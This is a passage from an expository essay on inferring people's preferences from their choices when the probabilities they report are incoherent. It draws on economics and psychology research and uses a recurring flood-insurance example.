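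Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward | Applied to the homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and buys cover anyway |
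| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She values buying cover for its own sake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She hates buying cover and always does what she hates |

A program that describes a planner and a reward needs only a short addition, which runs the planner on the reward, to produce the behaviour. So no explanation that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table contain very little besides the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

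A realistic explanation would have to include more, such as how strong each bias is and why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. This step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes. (Program length also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.)

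But simplicity would have trouble identifying the correct reward even if the conjecture were false. Reversing both the correct planner and the correct reward gives a planner that does as badly as possible by the opposite reward. This pair produces the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe. It would imply that the homeowner wants a flood but always makes the choice that serves that wish worst.

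*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares such explanations to a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can ignore the angels because the predictions are the same, but an AI system acting for the homeowner can't ignore the reversed explanation. It would prevent floods if it accepted one reward and cause them if it accepted the other.

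Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They think people share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

The theorem doesn't show that the assumptions have to be strong. If the homeowner maximises expected utility and assigns any positive probability to a flood, she can't want one, because p × L = 330 requires L to be positive. L must also be at least $330, because p can't be more than 1. Beyond that, the size of L is unsettled because her beliefs are unknown.

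In other cases, not knowing someone's beliefs can make it impossible to tell even the direction of a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently. Her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. If she wants the money and judges by the cards, she expects to win, so calling makes sense. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges by his confidence, she expects to lose, so calling also makes sense. She is rational under both explanations, but her rewards are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining how she reached her decision might distinguish the two. Asking her how likely she thought she was to win might also do so.

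### What other kinds of choices can add

Observing the same person in different environments can narrow the possibilities. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, apart from a constant, if the probabilities of each action's outcomes differ enough between them. The researcher must also know what the person believes in both environments, which normally means assuming rational expectations again.

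This method can give the wrong L when probabilities are incoherent. Suppose the council builds a wall that stops all river floods. The coherent neighbour, whose probabilities are 0.12 for a river flood, 0.18 for a rain flood and 0.30 for any flood, would lower his limit for flood cover from $330 to $198. Dividing the fall of $132 by 0.12 gives his correct L of $1,100. If the homeowner acts on her reports and her L is $1,500, her limit falls from 0.22 × 1,500, or $330, to 0.18 × 1,500, or $270. Dividing this fall of $60 by 0.12 gives an L of $500 instead of $1,500.

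Another approach is to study people whose goals are clear and infer their beliefs instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this with professional tennis players, who can serve to the opponent's left, to the right or at the body. It assumes that servers want to win and infers from their choice of direction how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. Most top players could have won more often by choosing differently. The best sequence of serves would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic didn't adapt. Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor choices mainly to mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, and less to an inability to work out the best serve.

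Their method gives each player one coherent set of probabilities, so it can detect false beliefs but not incoherent ones. It also works only when the goal is clear, and the researcher doesn't know the homeowner's L. To learn her beliefs from a bet for money and then use them to find L, the researcher would again have to know how much $100 would be worth to her after a flood.

Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If every diagnosis were certain, all sensible doctors would treat the same patients, so we couldn't infer from their choices how bad they think it is to treat a healthy patient compared with sending a sick one home. When the diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor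 who minimises expected harm treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, and we can infer from that threshold how the doctor compares the two mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to the homeowner if she sees a flood forecast every night and can pay $300 for pumps that would prevent any damage. Suppose she pays whenever the forecast is 20% or higher. Then 0.20 × L = $300, so L is $1,500. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 nights are enough to find her threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. That would put L between $1,200 and $2,000.

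This works only if she believes the forecasts. If she treats a forecast of 20% as a chance of 10%, her L is $3,000. Laidlaw and Russell generally assume that the decision-maker and the researcher both know the true probabilities, and they acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. They allow for some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But that doctor still makes the best decisions possible with those two measurements, so the result doesn't automatically extend to someone whose probabilities contradict each other.

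### The case for asking people

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about a person's beliefs rather than knowledge of them. Manski uses the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment, to show how much the inferred preferences can depend on this assumption. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer will also offer half if she thinks smaller offers are too likely to be rejected.

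Manski worked out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two sets of preferences and three sets of beliefs. For a $10 stake, the offers are as follows.

| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $5.00 | $5.00 |
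| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of everything | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $5, and two of those four are selfish. An experimenter who sees a $5 offer can't tell whether the proposer is selfish, but might be able to after asking how likely the proposer thought a smaller offer was to be accepted.

Economists long resisted asking people about their beliefs, on the grounds that one should trust what people do and not what they say. Manski looked for evidence behind this view and found little. He argues for asking because researchers who refuse to collect data on beliefs still have to make assumptions about them, usually without any way to check those assumptions.

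Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2007), in *Flexible Approximation of Subjective Expectations Using Probability Questions*, applied the idea to an investment game. The first player decides whether to give some money to a second player, who receives double the amount and decides how much to return. Investing could reflect trust or generosity. Players who invested expected to get more back than those who didn't, but for most investors the expected profit was too small to explain the decision. Bellemare and colleagues concluded that concern for the other player also mattered, which they could not have learned from the investments alone.

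They fitted a single smooth distribution to each player's stated probabilities. No single distribution fits the homeowner's answers, but if she based her limit on those answers, they still narrow L to $1,500 or $1,100. Manski mostly assumes that people report what they really believe.

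## Do people act on the probabilities they report?

Dividing the homeowner's $330 limit by a probability she reported gives L, the harm of a flood, only if she used that probability to set the limit. She might have acted on some other belief, or copied what her neighbours pay without thinking about probabilities. Economists who put reported beliefs into models of choice have the same problem with thousands of people, and a few have tested how closely people's choices match their reports. The match is much closer for some people than for others. But most of the tests used reports that the survey or the researcher had already made coherent, so they are weaker evidence about people like the homeowner, whose reports are incoherent.

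### Putting reports into a model of choice

Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, explain the method with a simplified model of a person's life. Each year until retirement, she decides whether to work and how much to spend. She doesn't know how long she will live, what wages employers will offer her, or how generous Social Security, the American state pension, will be when she retires. The model values each choice as follows:

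value of a choice = utility this year + β × s × expected value of her situation next year

Here s is her probability of surviving the year and β is her discount factor, so a lower β means less patience. Two more numbers describe how she trades spending against leisure and how much she dislikes risk.

Most economists take s from life tables, which assumes that people know their true chances of survival. Economists with survey data can use the person's own estimate instead. The choice matters because s and β appear only as a product, just as p and L do in the insurance example. Suppose a man's spending shows that he values next year's utility at 0.90 of this year's. If we use the life tables and they give him a 0.98 chance of surviving the year, β is about 0.92. If we use his own estimate and he puts the chance at 0.94, β is about 0.96, so he is more patient than we would infer from the life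 tables.

Once the beliefs are specified, the researcher looks for the preferences that best explain the choices. In maximum likelihood, the researcher adds random shifts in taste to the model, calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each trial set of preferences, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. When that takes too long, the researcher can use simulated moments, simulating many lives and choosing the preferences that bring certain averages closest to those in the data. The researcher can learn about how people value leisure from how much they work at each age, and about their patience from how much they save.

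Using reported beliefs instead of assumed ones can considerably change the preferences we infer. Koşar and O'Dea describe a 2014 study by Wang, who found that smokers underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. If we assume that smokers know the true risk, we have to explain their smoking partly by impatience. When Wang used smokers' reported beliefs instead, their estimated patience was substantially higher.

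This model can't accommodate incoherent answers. If someone reports a 60% chance of living to 75 and a 65% chance of living to 85, her chance of reaching 85 once she is 75 would have to be 0.65 / 0.60, or 108%. Researchers usually remove such problems before estimating the model, for instance by fitting a smooth survival curve to each person's answers. Gan and colleagues did this with a method that allows for people's tendency to answer 0 or 100%. Their curves explained better than life tables how older Americans ran down their savings, but the curves are the researchers' reconstruction of what people believed.

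Researchers can also use reported beliefs to predict what people will do without inferring their preferences. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (Bonhomme and Denis, 2023) directly estimates how Italian households' spending varies with their current income and with the income they expect. A permanent tax would lower both, so predicting its effect on spending requires both estimates.

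### Do reports help to explain choices?

Koşar and O'Dea list several cases in which adding people's reported beliefs to a model improved its predictions, which suggests that people don't ignore those beliefs when they choose. Nyarko and Schotter asked players in a two-person game what they expected their opponents to do, and a model using the answers predicted the players' own moves better than models that assumed other beliefs. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest studied the ultimatum game, in which a $5 offer could come from a fair-minded proposer or from a selfish one who expects lower offers to be rejected. Their model used the chances of acceptance that proposers reported, allowing for errors in the reports, and predicted offers better than a model that assumed rational expectations.

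*Pill, Patch, or Shot?* (Delavande, 2008) applied the approach to contraception. Delavande asked women how likely outcomes such as pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease would be with each method, and combined their answers with the methods they had chosen. Pregnancy, disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most.

Delavande's survey also allowed a rare check on the inferred preferences. The model estimates a dollar value for avoiding pregnancy, which is the counterpart of L. In an earlier working paper on the same survey, Delavande reports asking the women what they would pay for an imaginary contraceptive method that never failed. The median answer was very close to the model's estimate. That is encouraging, although a match between medians doesn't show that the model infers individual women's preferences correctly. The women's beliefs were also accurate on average, which made this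 a relatively easy case.

A model can improve for a whole group even if many people in the group ignore their own beliefs. To find out who uses them, a researcher has to compare people whose reports seem more meaningful with people whose reports seem less so.

### Stock ownership and precise beliefs

*The precision of subjective data and the explanatory power of economic models* (Drerup, Enke and von Gaudecker, 2017) makes this comparison for 2,072 Dutch people who handled their household's finances. About a quarter owned shares or other investments.

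In August 2013, Drerup and colleagues asked people to describe the next year's return on the Amsterdam stock index by distributing balls among eight ranges of possible returns. To encourage honest answers, they paid one person in ten up to €100, depending on accuracy. In September, they asked the same people for a single figure for the return over the next year. On average, this figure differed by 11.2 percentage points from the mean implied by the person's August answer. Changes in the market can't explain much of the difference, since the index stayed between 363 and 383 in those two months.

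In a standard economic formula, the share of her savings a person should put into stocks depends on her beliefs about their returns. The best share is (m + σ²/2) / (γσ²), where m is how much more she expects stocks to return than a savings account, σ is the standard deviation of the stock return (a measure of how uncertain it seems to her) and γ is her dislike of risk. If m is 4%, σ is 20% and γ is 3, she should put half her savings into stocks, because (0.04 + 0.02) / (3 × 0.04) = 0.5. She may still stay out of the market if investing is too much trouble or costs too much to set up.

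Drerup and colleagues combined these influences into two indices. The economic index contains m, σ and dislike of risk. The precision index contains the gap between the August and September answers, people's confidence in their estimates, and how clear and easy they found the questions. Both indices also include wealth, income, education and age. They then estimated the probability of owning stocks for each combination of the two indices, without assuming in advance how the indices would interact. If everyone acted on their beliefs to the same degree and reported them equally well, a rise in the economic index should have had about the same effect on stock ownership at every level of precision.

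Precision made a large difference. Among people at the 90th percentile of the precision index, the predicted chance of owning stocks rose from just under 20% to 70% as the economic index rose. At the 10th percentile, it never passed 30%. A simpler comparison splits the sample in half by the size of the gap between the two answers. In the half with smaller gaps, one more percentage point of expected return was associated with a 1.2-point higher chance of owning stocks, compared with 0.3 points in the other half.

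Part of the rise to 70% comes from wealth, which the economic index also includes and which matters much more than beliefs. Having over €30,000 instead of €10,000 or less raised the predicted chance of owning stocks by 37 percentage points, through both indices together. Increasing m by one standard deviation (8.1 percentage points) raised it by only 3.4 points. But the pattern remained when Drerup and colleagues reduced the economic index to m alone. Among precise reporters, the most optimistic were then twice as likely to own stocks as the most pessimistic, while among imprecise reporters optimism made little difference.

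### Careless answers or decisions made without beliefs?

Drerup and colleagues think many of the imprecise reporters don't use beliefs about returns when they decide whether to invest. Almost half of the Dutch population say they rely mostly on family, friends or professionals for important financial decisions, and others follow rules of thumb, such as subtracting their age from 100 to get the percentage to hold in stocks. People who decide in these ways have little reason to think about next year's return until an interviewer asks, so their answers are vague and unstable.

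Alternatively, everyone may act on a definite belief, and the imprecise answers may contain more report noise, which economists usually call measurement error. Noise would weaken the connection between reports and choices even if everyone's choices depended equally on their beliefs.

The difference matters for inferring preferences because better questions could reduce report noise, but they wouldn't let us recover L from the homeowner's $330 limit if she had based it on what her sister pays.

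One of Drerup and colleagues' three arguments against report noise is that averaging the August and September answers should cancel some of the noise and predict stock ownership better, but adding the September answer hardly helped. This isn't decisive, because the September answers seem to have been much noisier, and averaging a good measure with a very noisy one may be little better than using the good measure alone. The August averages had a standard deviation of only 6.2 points across people, too small to account for most of the 11.2-point average gap between the August and September answers.

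They also point out that imprecise reporters were less likely to own stocks. Careless answers by themselves would not keep people out of the market. But owning stocks gives people a reason to follow the market, so ownership could cause the more precise answers. In that case, the difference in ownership would not show how anyone had decided to invest.

The most persuasive evidence that some people decide in other ways comes from an experiment by Huck, Schmidt and Weizsäcker, in which less sophisticated investors responded less when the experimenters changed the incentives to invest. The experimenters knew the incentives exactly, so errors in reported beliefs can't explain the weak response. However, the experiment doesn't show that these are the same people who gave inconsistent answers in the Dutch survey. Both explanations are probably true of some people, and the Dutch data can't show how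 many.

The study mainly measures disagreement between two reports rather than incoherence as such, and reports can disagree for many reasons other than a breach of the probability rules. Someone who expects a return of 3% in August and 12% in September may have had a coherent belief each time. Distributing balls among ranges also makes it impossible for the parts to add up to more than the whole. The homeowner, however, might give the same incoherent answers (0.12, 0.18 and 0.22) every month, so that no two reports disagreed.

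### When choices or tastes affect the reports

People can also adjust the probability they report to fit a choice they have already made. A homeowner who has just bought flood cover may exaggerate the chance of a flood to justify the expense, which would make L look smaller than it is. Psychologists call the discomfort that motivates such adjustments cognitive dissonance.

Zafar (2010), in *Can Subjective Expectations Data Be Used in Choice Models?*, looked for such justification among students at Northwestern University. He asked 161 second-year students about the likely results of studying different subjects, such as whether they would enjoy the courses and find a job, and asked 117 of them again a year later. If students were justifying their choices, their views of the subject they were pursuing should have improved relative to their views of the subjects they had passed over. Only three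 of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about one. The result was also three in 20 for students who had not officially chosen a subject at the time of the first survey, and who therefore had less to justify then.

Zafar also checked whether students took less care over subjects they had rejected. Excluding answers close to 0 or 100%, they rounded to a similar extent for every subject. He also asked how their answers had changed since the first survey, and few got the direction wrong. On the chance of finding a job, 13 students made this mistake about their current subject and three about their least preferred or dropped subject, the opposite of what carelessness about rejected subjects would produce.

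These results are reassuring about one kind of bias, but a sample of 117 could miss a modest effect. Zafar also warns that students were thinking hard about the decision and could still easily change their minds, so they had less need to justify it than someone who has made an irreversible choice. He did not test whether their probabilities were coherent.

Even honest reports can mislead researchers if they are correlated with people's tastes. A student who loves economics may also expect to do well in it and earn a high salary. If she then chooses economics, a researcher may conclude that she cares about money when she mostly cares about economics.

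To separate beliefs from tastes, Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, changed students' beliefs and measured how their plans changed. In 2010, they surveyed 501 students at New York University and kept 488 for the analysis. They asked the students how much they would earn at 30 with a degree in each of several fields, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then told the students what graduates actually earned and asked again. Many had been badly wrong. On average, they had overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31%. The students answered again only minutes after receiving the information, so their tastes were unlikely to have changed in between.

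| Comparison | Rise in the chance of choosing a field, relative to humanities, for 1% higher expected relative earnings |
|---|---|
| Between students, before the information | 1.6% |
| Same students, before and after | 0.15% (not statistically significant) |
| Same students, leaving out changes in expected earnings of over $50,000 | 0.275% |

Comparing different students makes earnings look about ten times as important as comparisons within the same student do. Wiswall and Zafar conclude that students tend to expect higher earnings in the fields they like, and that taste matters far more than money in their choice of field.

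Random errors in the reports could also have produced a low figure for the same students, because the change between two answers includes the errors in both. Wiswall and Zafar consider this unlikely to explain such a large difference. A control group that answered twice without receiving information gave nearly the same answers both times, with a reliability of 0.984 (1 would mean no random error).

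The results show that students' stated plans respond to their stated beliefs, but only weakly. The results are weaker evidence about actual choices, since the students were reporting how likely they were to choose each field. The survey software also required the chances of the different fields to add up to 100, so a student whose answers were incoherent in this way would have had to change them before continuing.

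In the homeowner example, p and L may not be independent, because people who dread floods may also think them more likely. If homeowners who report higher probabilities pay more for insurance, some of the difference may come from dread. Comparing homeowners would then overstate how much they act on the probabilities they report.

### Why a weak link may not mean that people ignore their beliefs

A person can seem to ignore one of her beliefs even though she is acting on all of them. *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior* (Choukhmane and Earnest, 2026) presents a model in which someone who expects high returns from stocks may also expect high returns from housing and bonds, and so have little reason to move money into stocks. A researcher who asked only about stocks would wrongly conclude that this person's beliefs didn't affect her choices.

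Choukhmane and Earnest surveyed about 1,000 Americans in July 2025 to see which beliefs go together. They asked about ten topics, including stock returns, house prices, inflation, wages and survival. In January 2026 they surveyed 600 of the same people again, along with 400 new ones. Three common factors explained 53% of the variation in the answers. One covered stocks and houses, another interest rates and inflation, and the third jobs, wages and survival. People who expected high stock returns also tended to expect national house prices to rise (a correlation of 0.43), but their views on stocks were almost unrelated to how secure they felt in their jobs.

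Choukhmane and Earnest then simulated saving and investment over a lifetime with these correlated beliefs. When they took the correlations into account, the effect of expected stock returns on the share of savings in stocks was 21% smaller than when they varied that belief alone. The simulated people acted on their beliefs by design, so the link between one belief and investment could be weak even when people act on their beliefs. The simulation doesn't show how much of the weak link in real data these correlations explain.

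The survey also shows that a single report can be misleading. Choukhmane and Earnest asked people for their expected stock returns at both the start and the end of each survey. The two answers often differed even though the whole survey took only about a quarter of an hour, with correlations of 0.55 in the first round and 0.52 in the second. From these differences, they estimate that noise accounts for 63% of the variation in how people's answers changed between rounds. The correlation between the July and January answers was only 0.34, but correcting for noise raises it to 0.58.

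So beliefs about stock returns seem more stable than the reports, if the noise in the reports is random and independent across answers. People were asked twice only about stock returns, so the correction may not apply to other beliefs. The correction also doesn't show that each person has a single belief behind the noise. People with no settled view could produce the same correlations if a general optimism influenced the figures they made up each time.

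### How much weight should an incoherent person's reports get?

None of these studies compares how closely coherent and incoherent people act on the probabilities they report. The nearest evidence is the Dutch finding about imprecise reports. Extrapolating from it to incoherent reports is reasonable when imprecision and incoherence both come from not having thought about the question, but less so when the incoherence is small enough to be rounding, or when a person gives the same incoherent answers every time and makes choices that follow them.

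Giving every incoherent person's reports the same low weight would therefore be a mistake. A better weighting would depend on the size of the contradiction, whether the person repeats it, how confident she is, and whether her choices change when her reports do. Researchers can use data from a large group to estimate how much these signs matter, as Drerup and colleagues did, and use the result as a starting point for one person.

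Leaving out everyone whose reports are incoherent could also bias the sample. In the Dutch data, wealthier and better-educated people gave more precise reports. If the same is true of coherence, a researcher who kept only the coherent reports would learn mostly what wealthier and better-educated people want.

The most useful evidence about the homeowner would come from changing her beliefs, as Wiswall and Zafar did with the students. Suppose the council clears the river channel, and she lowers her chance of a river flood from 0.12 to 0.06 and of any flood from 0.22 to 0.20, while leaving rain at 0.18. If she sets her insurance limit by her answer for any flood, L is $1,500 and her limit should fall from $330 to $300. If she instead adds her answers for the two kinds of flood, L is $1,100 and her limit should fall to $264. One new limit could be a mistake, so the researcher would want to see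 how she responds to several pieces of news. If her limit stayed at $330 each time, she probably didn't set it by multiplying a loss by its probability, and correcting her three reports would not reveal L.

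## Can incoherence be treated as noise in what people report?

The homeowner may hold one coherent set of beliefs and contradict herself only because she reports them with random error. Errors that were as likely to raise an answer as to lower it would cancel out in an average, but people's average answers are subadditive. Some psychologists argue that another kind of random error doesn't cancel out and can cause this bias by itself. Their models can be used to estimate an underlying belief from her answers. The resulting value of L is higher than both $1,100 and $1,500, but it is correct only if she acts on a probability she never states.

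### How random errors can produce a bias

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) propose that people estimate an event's probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which it happened. Suppose the homeowner remembers 100 years, 20 of them with a flood. With a perfect memory, she would say 0.20. But if she mistakes each flood year for a dry one, and each dry year for a flood year, with probability 0.1, then on average she counts 18 of the 20 flood years and 8 of the 80 dry years as flood years, and says 0.26. The errors don't balance because she has more dry years to misread.

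If p is the underlying probability and d is the chance of misreading a case, then

average report = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Costello and Watts call this model probability theory plus noise. When d is 0.1, average reports range from 0.1 for something impossible to 0.9 for something certain, and the average report equals the probability only at 0.5.

Subadditivity follows from this model. Suppose n events exclude one another and their probabilities add up to p. Each report contains its own d, so the reports add up to (1 − 2d)p + nd on average. The average report for the whole, the event that any one of them happens, is (1 − 2d)p + d, which is lower by (n − 1)d. But the average reports for an event and its opposite add up to 1, because the noise raises one as much as it lowers the other. *Support Theory* found both patterns. In its study of how many children couples have, the ten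 groups cover practically every couple, so the model implies an average total of 1 + 8d. The actual total of 199% would put d at about 0.12.

Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy. The formula keeps probabilities in order, so the average report for "a flood and a power cut" can't be higher than the average for "a flood". But single reports vary around their averages, so the combination will sometimes get the higher number. This happens most often when the two probabilities are close, for instance if nearly every flood cuts the power. Even if they are equal, it should happen only half the time, well below the 85% for Linda. Costello and Watts attribute that higher rate to the form of the question, and cite experiments with bets or clearer options in which the rate was between 10% and 50%.

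They later extended the model so that people misread combinations more often than single events. Suppose d is 0.1 for single events and 0.2 for combinations. An event with an underlying probability of 0.05 then gets an average report of 0.14, and a combination with a probability of 0.04 gets 0.22. The extended model allows error rates above 50%, but it also gives researchers another unknown to estimate before they can recover anyone's beliefs.

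### Sums in which the noise should cancel

For any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). If d is the same for every report, it appears twice on each side, so the difference between the two reported sums should average zero however noisy people are. In other sums, one or two d's should be left over.

Costello and Watts tested this with questions about the weather on a random day in Ireland. In one experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", and made conjunction errors 49% of the time. In another, 66 students judged nine pairs and made conjunction errors 46% of the time.

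| Combination of reports | d's left over | Average result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B), first experiment | 0 | 0.7 |
| The same, second experiment | 0 | −3.9 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A, and three similar sums | 1 | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A) − (A or B), and one similar sum | 2 | 48.7 and 52.7 |

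The results are close to the predictions if d is about 0.25. Costello and Watts argue that people who used rules of thumb instead of probability theory would produce these results only if their biases happened to cancel in the right places.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each sum with two d's left over is two of the one-d sums added together, so it has to be about twice as large. Some rules of thumb also make the first sum zero. For example, someone might judge "A and B" by averaging the two separate probabilities with 70% of the weight on the smaller, and judge "A or B" with 70% of the weight on the larger. The two answers then add up to exactly the probability of A plus the probability of B. Costello and Watts reply that an average always lies above the smaller number, so this rule predicts conjunction errors for almost every pair, but for many pairs people rarely make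 them.

They also found that students with a higher estimated d made more conjunction errors (correlation 0.57). But both measures used the same answers, so a student who overstated the chance of "A and B" would get both a higher d and a conjunction error. There was no such correlation in the marble experiment, which measured random variation separately.

The zero sums have also been close to zero for other topics. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (2018), Costello and Watts report results for 16 pairs of events, some of them political, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. The average of the first sum was within 0.08 of zero for 15 of the pairs. The sums with one d left over were between 0.20 and 0.28 for weather and around 0.4 for political and economic events, so a researcher can't assume d is the same for every topic.

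### An adjustment instead of an error

The same averages could come from a sensible correction for small samples. Suppose the homeowner can recall only three years, none with a flood. It would be rash to say that floods are impossible. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this by starting from a mild assumption about the probability and updating it by Bayes' rule. This amounts to adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. Someone who recalls S floods in N years reports (S + β)/(N + 2β). With β = 1, the homeowner reports 1/5 instead of 0.

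On average, S is N × p, so

average report = [N/(N + 2β)]p + β/(N + 2β)

If we write d for β/(N + 2β), then N/(N + 2β) is 1 − 2d, which gives the noise model's formula again. The two models make the same predictions about average reports for single events. Their predictions also match for combinations of events if people recall fewer cases for those, since this has the same effect as misreading more often. But d now measures people's caution rather than how often they misread cases. A person who uses the same adjustment for every question gives incoherent answers, but each answer is usually closer to the underlying probability than the raw proportion from a few cases would be.

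The noise model and the Bayesian sampler differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, a person can misread both the frost and the ice, while the Bayesian sampler treats a conditional probability like any other probability. Zhu and colleagues chose pairs of events that nearly always occur together, for which the noise model predicts that certain sums of reports will average zero. Their Bayesian sampler predicts positive averages for unlikely events ("icy" and "frosty" weather in England) and negative averages for likely ones ("normal" and "typical" weather). Among 59 students, seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts.

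The Bayesian sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 of these students, compared with 18 for the noise model. In an experiment with more weakly related events, it best fitted those of 52 of 84 participants. When Zhu and colleagues fitted every separate answer instead of the averages, the noise model fitted as well or better unless they assumed that people recall few cases. They concede that the noise model could match the Bayesian sampler if it treated conditional probabilities the same way.

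The spread of repeated answers gives a clearer test. Let m be the average of a person's answers to one question, and N the number of cases the person recalls for each answer.

- Noise model: variance = m(1 − m)/N
- Bayesian sampler: variance = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N

Suppose a person is asked several times how likely an event is, and she has never experienced it. In the noise model, her answers vary because she misreads a different number of cases each time. In the Bayesian sampler, her answers are identical because she counts zero cases each time and makes the same adjustment.

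Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (2023), looked for the extra negative term in four experiments that asked each question three times, and found it in all four. One experiment asked about future events, such as an early British election. Typing errors and misunderstandings would add to the variance, so they can't explain a negative term. Rounding might contribute to it, because rounding can turn three slightly different answers near zero into the same answer. The estimates imply that people recall only about three to seven cases for each answer and that d is between 0.04 and 0.08.

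The data so far favour the Bayesian sampler, but only as a partial explanation. A d of 0.08 is much lower than the 0.25 implied by the Irish weather sums. The two figures come from different participants and methods, but if both are roughly right, caution about small samples accounts for only part of the incoherence. Sundh and colleagues accept that misreading may also contribute.

### What these models leave out

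In both models, d pulls an answer towards the middle of the scale regardless of the wording or order of the questions. But people's estimates of the probability of "death from natural causes" rise when the question mentions common examples, such as heart attacks, and fall when it mentions rare ones. Zhu and colleagues reply that a more realistic memory search would start from the examples in the question and move to similar cases. This is plausible, but the answer would then depend on the starting point as well as on d, and the simple formula would no longer recover p.

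Another problem is that both models require the average reports for an event and its opposite to add up to 1. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) cites several violations of this requirement, including the superadditive answers that Macchi and colleagues reported.

Order effects are the main argument for a rival theory. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 76% of people said Al Gore was honest when that question came first, but only 66% did when it followed the same question about Bill Clinton. *A quantum theoretical explanation for probability judgment errors* (Busemeyer, Franco and colleagues, 2011) uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which answering one question can change the probabilities for the next. This approach predicts that the share of people who answer yes to both questions, plus the share who answer no to both, will be the same in either order. In the Gallup poll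 the two totals differed by 0.3 percentage points, and the prediction has held up well across 72 surveys and experiments.

Costello and Watts reply that their model can also produce this result if the earlier question affects which memories come to mind. They also argue that the quantum model can't explain their sums. The quantum model implies that the probability estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the estimate for A, or that the matching sum must hold for B, depending on which event people consider first. In the experiments, both sums were off by at least 0.20.

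The quantum theorists have since produced a new model, the Quantum Sequential Sampler. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the noise model and the Bayesian sampler on 16 sums that should equal 1, using the largest set of probability judgements yet collected. The quantum model predicted the averages better, although it also had limitations.

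This dispute matters for inferring preferences because the homeowner has no fixed p for a correction to recover if a question about rain changes what she believes about floods. A researcher could look for such a change by asking her the three questions in different orders.

### Correcting the homeowner's answers

Suppose one of these models is right about her and d is the same for all three answers. The parts should then exceed the whole by d, so d = 0.12 + 0.18 − 0.22 = 0.08. Solving the formula for p gives p = (report − d)/(1 − 2d), or (report − 0.08)/0.84.

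| Event | Stated probability | Underlying probability |
|---|---|---|
| River flood | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| Rain flood | 0.18 | 0.119 |
| Any flood | 0.22 | 0.167 |

The underlying probabilities are coherent. The chance of any flood is 0.14/0.84, or 1/6, so L = 330 × 6 = $1,980. This is more than both face-value answers, $1,500 and $1,100, because under the models she overstates every small probability, including the one for any flood.

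The calculation assumes that she based her $330 limit on the underlying 1/6, and neither model gives much reason to think so. In both, the distortion arises while a person forms an estimate, not when she reports it. If she estimated the probability the same way when she thought about insurance, she probably acted on something close to 0.22, and L is about $1,500. In the Bayesian sampler, acting on the adjusted estimate would even be sensible, since the adjustment makes it more accurate. Defending the $1,980 figure would require explaining why the distortion affects her answers to an interviewer but not her decisions.

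Separate insurance prices would help settle this. If L is $1,980 and she acts on the underlying probabilities, she should pay up to about $94 for river cover and $236 for rain cover, which add up to $330. If L is $1,500 and she acts on her stated probabilities, she should pay up to $180 for river cover and $270 for rain cover.

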